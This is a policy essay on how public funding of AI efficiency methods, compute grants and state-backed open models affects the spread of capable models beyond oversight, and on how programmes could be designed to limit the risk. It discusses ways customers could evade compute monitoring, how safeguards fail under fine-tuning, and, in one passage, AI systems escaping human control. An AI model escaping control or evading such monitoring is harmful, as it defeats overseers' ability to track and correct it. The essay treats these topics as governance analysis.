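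When *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) came out in June 2023, local users already had several 4-bit tools, including llama.cpp, which the paper mentions. *AWQ* found that about 1% of a model's weights matter far more than the rest, and that scaling those weights up before rounding reduces the rounding error. At 3 bits, this lowered the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 23.54 with plain rounding to 11.39, close to the unrounded model's 10.86. The team's software also ran models up to 1.7 times as fast as llama.cpp on a small Nvidia computer.

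Public funding's contribution to AWQ is impossible to isolate. Lin and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation alongside Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, a joint MIT and IBM laboratory, and an MIT hardware programme. Some of the researchers also worked at Nvidia. Without the government grant, they might have done the same work with the other sponsors' money, done it later, or done something else. Nvidia, Google, Intel, Amazon and AMD had all adopted the method by the paper's final version, which suggests they valued it enough to have paid for something similar.

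FlashAttention is probably the most important of these methods for training. Standard software calculates how each token in a text relates to every other one and writes the table of results to a chip's main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that stay in the chip's much faster internal memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, used it to train a small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days. On the same chips, Nvidia's training software took 4.7 days and Hugging Face's took 9.5.

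FlashAttention was a 1.7-fold gain over Nvidia's software. If nobody else had found it and it applied to all training, it would be worth about three months of progress at 8.4-fold a year. But parts of it already existed in private companies. The researchers started from code that Nvidia had written for short texts, and Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had already published an algorithm that used similar blocks, which saved memory but was no faster than standard software. FlashAttention's funders included the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the army and navy research offices, and about twenty companies. The largest AI developers train with longer texts and more chips than anyone else, so they gained at least as much as small developers.

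vLLM shows that private donors will pay for free software as well. It manages the key-value cache in small pages, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory, so a server can fit more users' requests at once. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) reports two to four times the throughput of earlier systems. Its acknowledgements list gifts from companies such as Google, Intel, Microsoft and Uber, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but no government grant. Public money was not wholly absent, since one gift came from a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi and the project began at the University of California, Berkeley. By October 2023, Nvidia had released serving software that used the same paging idea. That is evidence of how quickly companies copy a good method, though not of whether Nvidia would have thought of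 it alone.

At the inference rate of 13-fold a year, vLLM's gain would equal three to six months of progress if none of it would have happened without public money, and most of the benefit went to providers that serve many customers, whose use somebody can monitor. Public money therefore plausibly brought each of the four methods forward by a matter of months. All four are famous successes, so a typical research grant surely achieves less. These estimates also leave out the basic research behind the methods. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks for decades when few companies were interested, and without it the whole field might have developed years later. That is a good argument for the importance of public research, but it is weak evidence of what another grant would achieve now that so many companies are working on the same problems.

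### Publicly supported models when they came out

The effect of public money is simpler to test for a finished model. If a better model was already free to download on the day of release, the new model brought nobody closer to its level of general capability.

Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre on 15 trillion tokens covering more than 1,000 languages. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the rule of thumb. That is more than the 4.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. In its developers' tests of general language understanding, Apertus was about level with a Llama model from July 2024 and behind a Qwen model from September 2024.

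South Korea came much closer to the best available models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models and gave them chips and data, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models. LG published one of the first of these models, K-EXAONE, around the start of 2026. On LG's own set of tests, it did slightly better on average than Qwen3-235B, from July 2025. The best open models had improved little since then on Epoch AI's index. Qwen3-235B scored 146, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December, scored less than a point higher.

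India chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, in April 2025 and gave it subsidised access to 4,096 H100s. Sarvam published the weights of a 105-billion-parameter model in March 2026 and compared it mainly with mid-sized open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Weights published | About level with, on its developer's tests | A leading downloadable model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Llama 3.1-70B (July 2024) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025), index score 146 |
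| K-EXAONE | Around January 2026 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), index score 146 |
| Sarvam 105B | March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), index score 141 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), index score 148 |

Developers choose their own tests and the models they compare against, so the third column is rough and probably overstates how well the new models perform. Even by those comparisons, none of the three gave the public a general capability that it could not already download. For example, someone looking for help with a cyberattack in September 2025 would have had no reason to pick Apertus.

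Without public support for K-EXAONE, LG would probably still have released another strong open-weight model, though perhaps a smaller one or a few months later. The company was already publishing such models in July 2025, a month before the government chose its teams.

The three models may well add something in narrower areas. The Apertus team published its training data and code as well as the weights, so other developers can learn more from its release than from downloading Qwen. Sarvam built its model to work well in Indian languages, where small quantised models can be very poor. This benefits hundreds of millions of people, but it could also help someone write convincing fraudulent messages in Tamil or Marathi. If public money has made any unmonitored misuse easier through these models, that misuse is more likely to be fraud in languages that American and Chinese developers neglect than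 advanced hacking.

At least one state-funded model has led the field of open models. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, which topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The institute soon allowed free commercial use, which Meta did not allow for LLaMA. Falcon led partly because the ranking used a version of one test on which LLaMA did unusually badly. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a more permissive licence than LLaMA's. On a generous reading, Abu Dhabi's money gave companies a strong model they could legally use about two months sooner than they would otherwise have had one.

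Falcon could lead because private companies were then publishing few good models with usable licences. A subsidised model could lead again if those companies stop publishing. Meta, which had published the Llama weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Chinese companies stopped publishing altogether, whether by choice or on Beijing's orders, a model like K-EXAONE might become the best that anyone could download, and its subsidy, which adds almost nothing today, would add a lot. It is hard to predict how much the British SOFAIR lab will add, because its funding may last six years and nobody knows what private developers will be giving away in 2032.

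### Whether grants replace private money

A company that wins a compute grant can use it to save money or to buy more compute. Suppose it had planned to spend C$500,000 with a Canadian cloud provider, and Canada's fund now covers 80% of its costs. It can run the same project and save C$400,000, in which case the grant adds no compute. Or it can still spend C$500,000 of its own money and buy C$2.5 million of compute, five times what it had planned. Most recipients probably do something in between.

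Economists who have studied this problem in research grants have reached different results. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that grants from a large American programme for small firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) found much more benefit in the US Department of Energy's part of that programme. Howell compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off for an award, since the two groups should be similar apart from the money. An early grant of about US$150,000 nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. The later grants, of around US$1 million, had little effect.

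Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini used a similar comparison in a 2014 study of research subsidies in northern Italy. Overall, subsidized firms did not invest significantly more. Small firms raised their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, but larger ones apparently used it to replace their own money. In both Howell's results and the Italian ones, grants made the most difference to firms that could not easily find money elsewhere.

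Canada's fund only partly fits this pattern. It excludes large companies, but the entry requirements that screen out hopeless projects also favour companies that could have paid for at least some of the compute themselves.

Vouchers provide some of the cleanest evidence, because governments have occasionally given them out by lottery. In 2004 the Dutch government held a lottery for €7,500 vouchers that small firms could spend on research by universities and public institutes. Maarten Cornet, Björn Vroomen and Marc van der Steeg found that eight in ten vouchers paid for a project the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one for a project it would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. A later British trial gave small firms in the Manchester area £4,000 vouchers for creative services such as design. Hasan Bakhshi and colleagues found that recipients were more innovative than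 non-recipients six months after their projects ended, but the difference had faded by twelve months.

So a small voucher can get a firm to try something new, but the effect may not last. None of these programmes paid for computing, and there appears to be no published evaluation of compute vouchers or cloud credits that measures what recipients would have bought without them. AI companies may respond differently, because compute is often their largest cost after staff, and investors have been eager to pay for it.

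Compute, unlike design advice, is also scarce. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its expected investment for 2026 by US$5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. When every available chip is already in use, a subsidised start-up gets computing time partly by outbidding someone else. The start-up gains, but the total compute in use barely changes until higher prices lead someone to build more.

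### When cloud credits reduce unmonitored use

A subsidy can also slow the spread of capable models beyond compute-based oversight, the opposite of what critics fear. If the insurance firm had received cloud credits instead of an equipment grant, it might never have bought its workstation.

The overall effect of cloud credits depends on what firms would have done without them and what they do when the credits run out. In an invented example, 100 small firms receive credits. Without them, 60 would have rented cloud services anyway, 15 would have bought their own machines and 25 would not have used AI at all. The credits only lower the bills of the 60, but they move the 15 onto monitored servers and introduce the 25 to AI there. When the credits run out, some of the 25 may find a workstation cheaper than renting. If five of them buy workstations and the 15 stay in the cloud, the programme has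 cut the number of firms running models privately from 15 to five. With the 15 still in the cloud, the programme would increase that number only if more than 15 of the 25 bought workstations.

The numbers for real programmes might be quite different, and nobody has collected them. A survey could do so cheaply by asking past recipients what they had planned to use before the award and what they use a year after it ends. Their answers would not be fully reliable, because a firm that wants another grant has a reason to exaggerate the effect of the first. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants of similar quality would be better, and governments already have those applicants' names.

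The count of firms also leaves out any models they publish. One good model that runs on an office computer could matter more than the ten firms, unless an equally good model was already free to download.

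## How programmes could be designed to limit the risk

The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small firms up to £400,000 each in cloud credits for AI research, with room for about 20 projects. Assessors scored applications partly on what difference the support would make. If too many suitable firms applied, a ballot would choose among them, and the government expects both winners and losers to take part in surveys and interviews. A ballot would give the evaluators two groups of firms that differ only by chance, as the Dutch voucher lottery did. Twenty winners is a small sample, but asking both groups a year later where they run their models would cost almost nothing.

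### Conditions on subsidised compute

Applicants to the British call needed a company registration number, and users had to accept operating rules backed by civil and criminal penalties. The call lists no test for the models that firms produce. At the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier for Canada's fund, £400,000 buys about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a small general-purpose model but is only about 4% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a full safety review of every recipient would be excessive.

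Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, advised the British government to require more review for larger awards of public compute. With illustrative limits, a programme might ask for proof of identity below 10²³ FLOP, add a written release plan above that, and require outside testing above 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that spent its whole British award on one training run would then have to write a plan, and only larger awards, such as Canada's biggest, would need testing.

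Tiers based on compute would miss distillation, which can take very little compute. A programme could therefore ask every recipient, whatever the size of its award, which model it started from and where its training data came from. Some recipients would lie, but an honest firm could probably answer in an afternoon.

Much of the information needed for usage records already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware-based forms of oversight by how close they are to working. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now because they show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically on customers who disguise their work. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to watch for customers whose chip-hours approach a legal threshold,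 without looking at their data or code.

A customer can avoid such checks by splitting work among several providers. A grant office could detect some of this splitting because it pays the subsidised bills and can add up the chip-hours. It would still miss compute that the customer bought entirely with its own money, and it could not track the weights once they had been downloaded.

These checks would be a light burden for most small firms, but reading what their users type would be a much heavier one. Ansari points out in the study of inference that checking individual requests intrudes on privacy more than checking training runs does. A legal clinic might refuse credits on those terms and buy a workstation instead, so very strict monitoring could end up covering fewer users.

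### Tests before a funded model's release

A funder has most control over a model before anyone publishes the weights. OpenAI set a useful precedent in August 2025 by testing its gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risk. The best models came within five points of the estimated human expert score. These results were a weaker reason to withhold the weights because DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well.

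The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's marginal risk as the extra risk its release creates for society. A funder can assess this by comparing a new model with what people already have. On general capability, Switzerland's Apertus would have passed this comparison quickly. But every developer can point to the previous release, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases over many releases can add up to a large one. A funder should therefore look at the absolute score too, and investigate if it keeps rising even when each comparison suggests little added risk.

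The tests also have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Tse and colleagues want developers to remove their own safeguards and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks before measuring what it can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to capability, likewise calls for safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, and warns that test results for the original model do not apply to fine-tuned, quantised or merged versions. Even a good test will miss abilities that appear later when someone gives the model better tools.

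This kind of testing needs specialists and would be harder for a university lab to afford than for Meta. The simplest solution is for the state to test the models it funds, since AISI already tests other developers' open models. A model clearly weaker than those already available would need only a short comparison with them.

Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training text, a precaution that stays with the weights. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. One kind of patch failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. However, a user can give a filtered model a dangerous document to work from. Filtering is also little help to a start-up that adapts somebody else's finished model.

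### Staged release

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, with developers publishing the weights of green models, withholding those of red models, and releasing yellow models gradually or only to approved users. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through its own servers, and finally by publishing the weights. A staged release can give defenders a head start against a model that builds browser attacks, as GLM-5.3 does, but this protection ends once the developer publishes the weights.

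Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download some of the most capable models, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. This would keep out casual misusers, but only until an approved user leaked the files. Somebody would also have to pay for checks and security, and a small company with no research record might never get access. Restricting a model like Apertus would have inconvenienced Swiss users for very little gain in safety, because stronger models were already free.

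### Hosted access instead of chips

A grant office could offer an insurance firm credits for a hosted model and ask for a reason before paying for a workstation to run one locally. Heim and Anderljung recommended that any British compute fund include a hosting service, so that people could use publicly trained models without downloading them. They cite scientists who used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and found several predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A host could block results above a chosen level of toxicity, but nobody can enforce that limit on a private copy.

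The research centre GovAI (2023) recommended that the UK's public compute service also offer access to private companies' frontier models. This would let academics examine those models without having to train similar ones.

Hosting does not affect people who prefer to download a free model. It also works poorly for firms with confidential files or unreliable internet connections, so a sensible programme would allow exceptions for them and for safety researchers who need the weights. The insurance firm might well qualify because its claim letters are confidential.

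### Priority for defence and safety

When a programme has more applicants than places, it could favour defensive and safety work. The British call scores applications on national benefit, research impact, additionality and deliverability, and a fifth criterion for defensive and safety work would be simple to add. Defensive work helps even against attackers who cannot be detected through any programme, because fixing a software flaw protects against them whichever model they use.

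Some applicants would relabel ordinary projects as defensive, and a tool that helps a hospital find security flaws could also help a thief find them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes a useful rule that a developer's declared purpose cannot lower a model's risk tier. For example, if a model intended for schools has dangerous capabilities, those capabilities determine who may have it.

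Small firms with useful but unrelated projects, such as scheduling dental appointments, would lose the most. Compute may also be the wrong thing to give defenders. A hospital with old software needs people to install security updates more than it needs processors. The British pilot already supplies research software engineers to projects that need them, and a defensive programme could do the same.

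### Restraint, oversight of leaders or resilience

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments may one day need far stronger measures. If they judged further frontier development too dangerous, they would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that improves general capabilities or makes it easier to train across many small sites. Other countries would verify compliance. People could still run existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

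Barnett proposes measures that would keep this regime possible, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, but does not propose adopting the regime today. Efficiency research undermines the regime because compute thresholds fail once a small, unmonitored cluster can train a dangerous model. The BOLD Lab's search for more efficient methods would probably have to stop under it. ARIA's hope of relying less on advanced chip factories also conflicts with keeping production concentrated. Doubleword's work on running existing models would be easier to allow.

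Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a good reason to keep options open, but a grant office can't use it to decide how much useful research to give up. Stopping public grants would also achieve little if private laboratories continued the same work. Barnett's regime would restrict both publicly funded and private research, which makes it more coherent than a ban on subsidies alone but much harder to agree on.

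Pilz and colleagues focus on the largest developers, which are likely to discover most dangerous capabilities first. They want governments to require these developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find. Governments would then use the time before the capabilities spread to build defences, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and controls on laboratory equipment. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, they would consider limits on development and release. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes need to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

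Whether defenders have enough time depends on the capability lag, which has recently been four to seven months on cyber tasks. A hospital may need longer than that just to replace an old system. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that some defensive systems would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which creates its own risks.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between overseeing frontier AI and trying to keep a fixed capability out of the wrong hands. Frontier AI continues to need huge computing clusters, so governments can watch it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

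Toner gives the name "adaptation buffer" to the period before a capability spreads, which she would use to strengthen defences. She supports limited delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, but she does not support restricting access indefinitely. She accepts that fast progress could make the buffer too short, and she does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control. Barnett's main concerns include such systems, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. They disagree most clearly over long-term controls on small users and on research that makes capabilities cheaper.

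In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single bottleneck. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. Research like the BOLD Lab's could produce such a breakthrough, though a private laboratory might make it first. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that governments would need ever wider powers over what people may publish to enforce non-proliferation, and they recall the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software.

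Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, for example by paying experts to look for flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. This protects people wherever the attacker's model runs. But it takes money and cooperation from many agencies, and they admit that the US government has done little so far. Their historical comparison is also only partly reassuring, because although software that automatically finds flaws eventually helped defenders, early internet attacks caused billions of dollars in damage before defences improved.

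*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides defensive work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Against insurance fraud, penalties might deter some people from making false claims, better checks could catch others before payment, and investigators could try to recover money already paid. None of these measures requires knowing which model wrote a false claim. Similar measures may be too slow or too weak against a severe biological attack, so resilience works better for fraud than for some catastrophes.

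### Openness and independence

Hosted access and large monitored data centres make oversight easier, but they give a few companies and governments more control over who can use AI. Tse and colleagues list competition, privacy and support for neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. Ravindran and colleagues argue that India should be able to inspect, adapt and operate its own systems. They want services designed for local languages from the start, and shared public infrastructure so that each organisation does not have to build everything itself.

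These aims do not all require open-weight models at the frontier. A clinic that needs to summarise notes in Tamil could use a small model. Governments could fund such models with few restrictions and test more capable ones carefully. This distinction fails if a developer makes the clinic's model by lightly adapting a powerful general one, because many of the original abilities may remain. A funder therefore needs to know which base model the developer used as well as the intended use.

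Openness also helps oversight, because outside researchers can examine an open model without its developer's permission. Closing every publicly funded model would lose that benefit even where release added negligible risk. But independence from foreign suppliers does not make a dangerous capability safer. The case for releasing the first model with a particular harmful capability is much weaker than the case for releasing another ordinary model that summarises Tamil text.

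### Supplements to training thresholds

Lawmakers could tie duties to a model's capabilities, to the companies that run models, or to the hardware. Some of these approaches are already law, but none lets authorities see what a person does with a model at home.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on someone running a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Law in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 | None |
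| Designating a model by its capabilities | Law in the EU | None directly; duties fall on the provider |
| Access tiers based on capability | Proposal | Could limit which new models are available |
| Duties on inference providers | Proposal; absent from the threshold regimes Ansari surveys | None |
| Meters inside AI chips | Proposal needing more research | None on existing machines |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Voluntary guideline | Only through changes made before release |

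Rules triggered by a model's capabilities can cover small models that training-compute thresholds miss, but only after someone tests those models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a policy debate over whether open-weight models should face stricter tests or be exempt from some reporting duties.

Inference providers could be required to check customers' identities, keep usage records or act against suspicious accounts. Ansari notes that existing proposals for identity checks mostly assume a few large customers with long training jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. A fixed compliance cost would be a greater burden for a small hosting company than for Amazon, and could push customers towards the largest providers. The checks would also make running a model privately more attractive to anyone who objected to them.

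Hardware controls could in principle apply to private machines. One design for on-chip metering puts about 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks count down an allowance of authorised computation and can disable the chip when the allowance runs out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread.

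If work started now, such meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If algorithmic efficiency improved 6-fold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by mid-2032. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that training in five months. Progress may well slow before then, but at that rate, meters designed to catch large training runs would arrive too late for this capability. They would also not cover chips that people already own.

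Ordinary criminal law applies at home, including to someone who uses a private model to commit insurance fraud, but investigators have to discover the crime first.

### If other countries keep paying

A government could avoid contributing to the spread of capable AI by withdrawing its efficiency subsidies, but other governments and companies would continue to fund efficiency work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that Chinese city vouchers cover 40–50% of computing costs. It also lists registration of large language models among the Chinese conditions of access, so there is a precedent for placing conditions on a model as well as its developer.

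The effect of withdrawing funding depends on how many others are looking for the same improvement. Suppose ten equally good teams are searching independently, and each would find a given method once every ten years on average. The first success then takes a year on average. If one government stops funding its team, the average wait grows by about 41 days. With two teams, the same decision would increase the average wait from five years to ten.

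Withdrawing support for a crowded research field would do little to slow the spread of capability. The country would lose trained researchers and some influence over how developers test and release their models. Ending cloud credits could also lead some firms to buy their own machines, which no cloud provider could monitor. Attaching conditions to the money would usually preserve more oversight than withdrawing it, although a firm that disliked the conditions could look for funding elsewhere.

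A country that cuts back on these subsidies need not lose out in the long run. RAND argues that countries slower to reach advanced AI could eventually pull ahead if early adopters suffer serious disruption and the slower countries manage the risks better. This supports spending any savings on resilience, but it is a weaker reason to cut research that few others would pay for, such as safety studies or models for small languages, because the public would lose most from those cuts.
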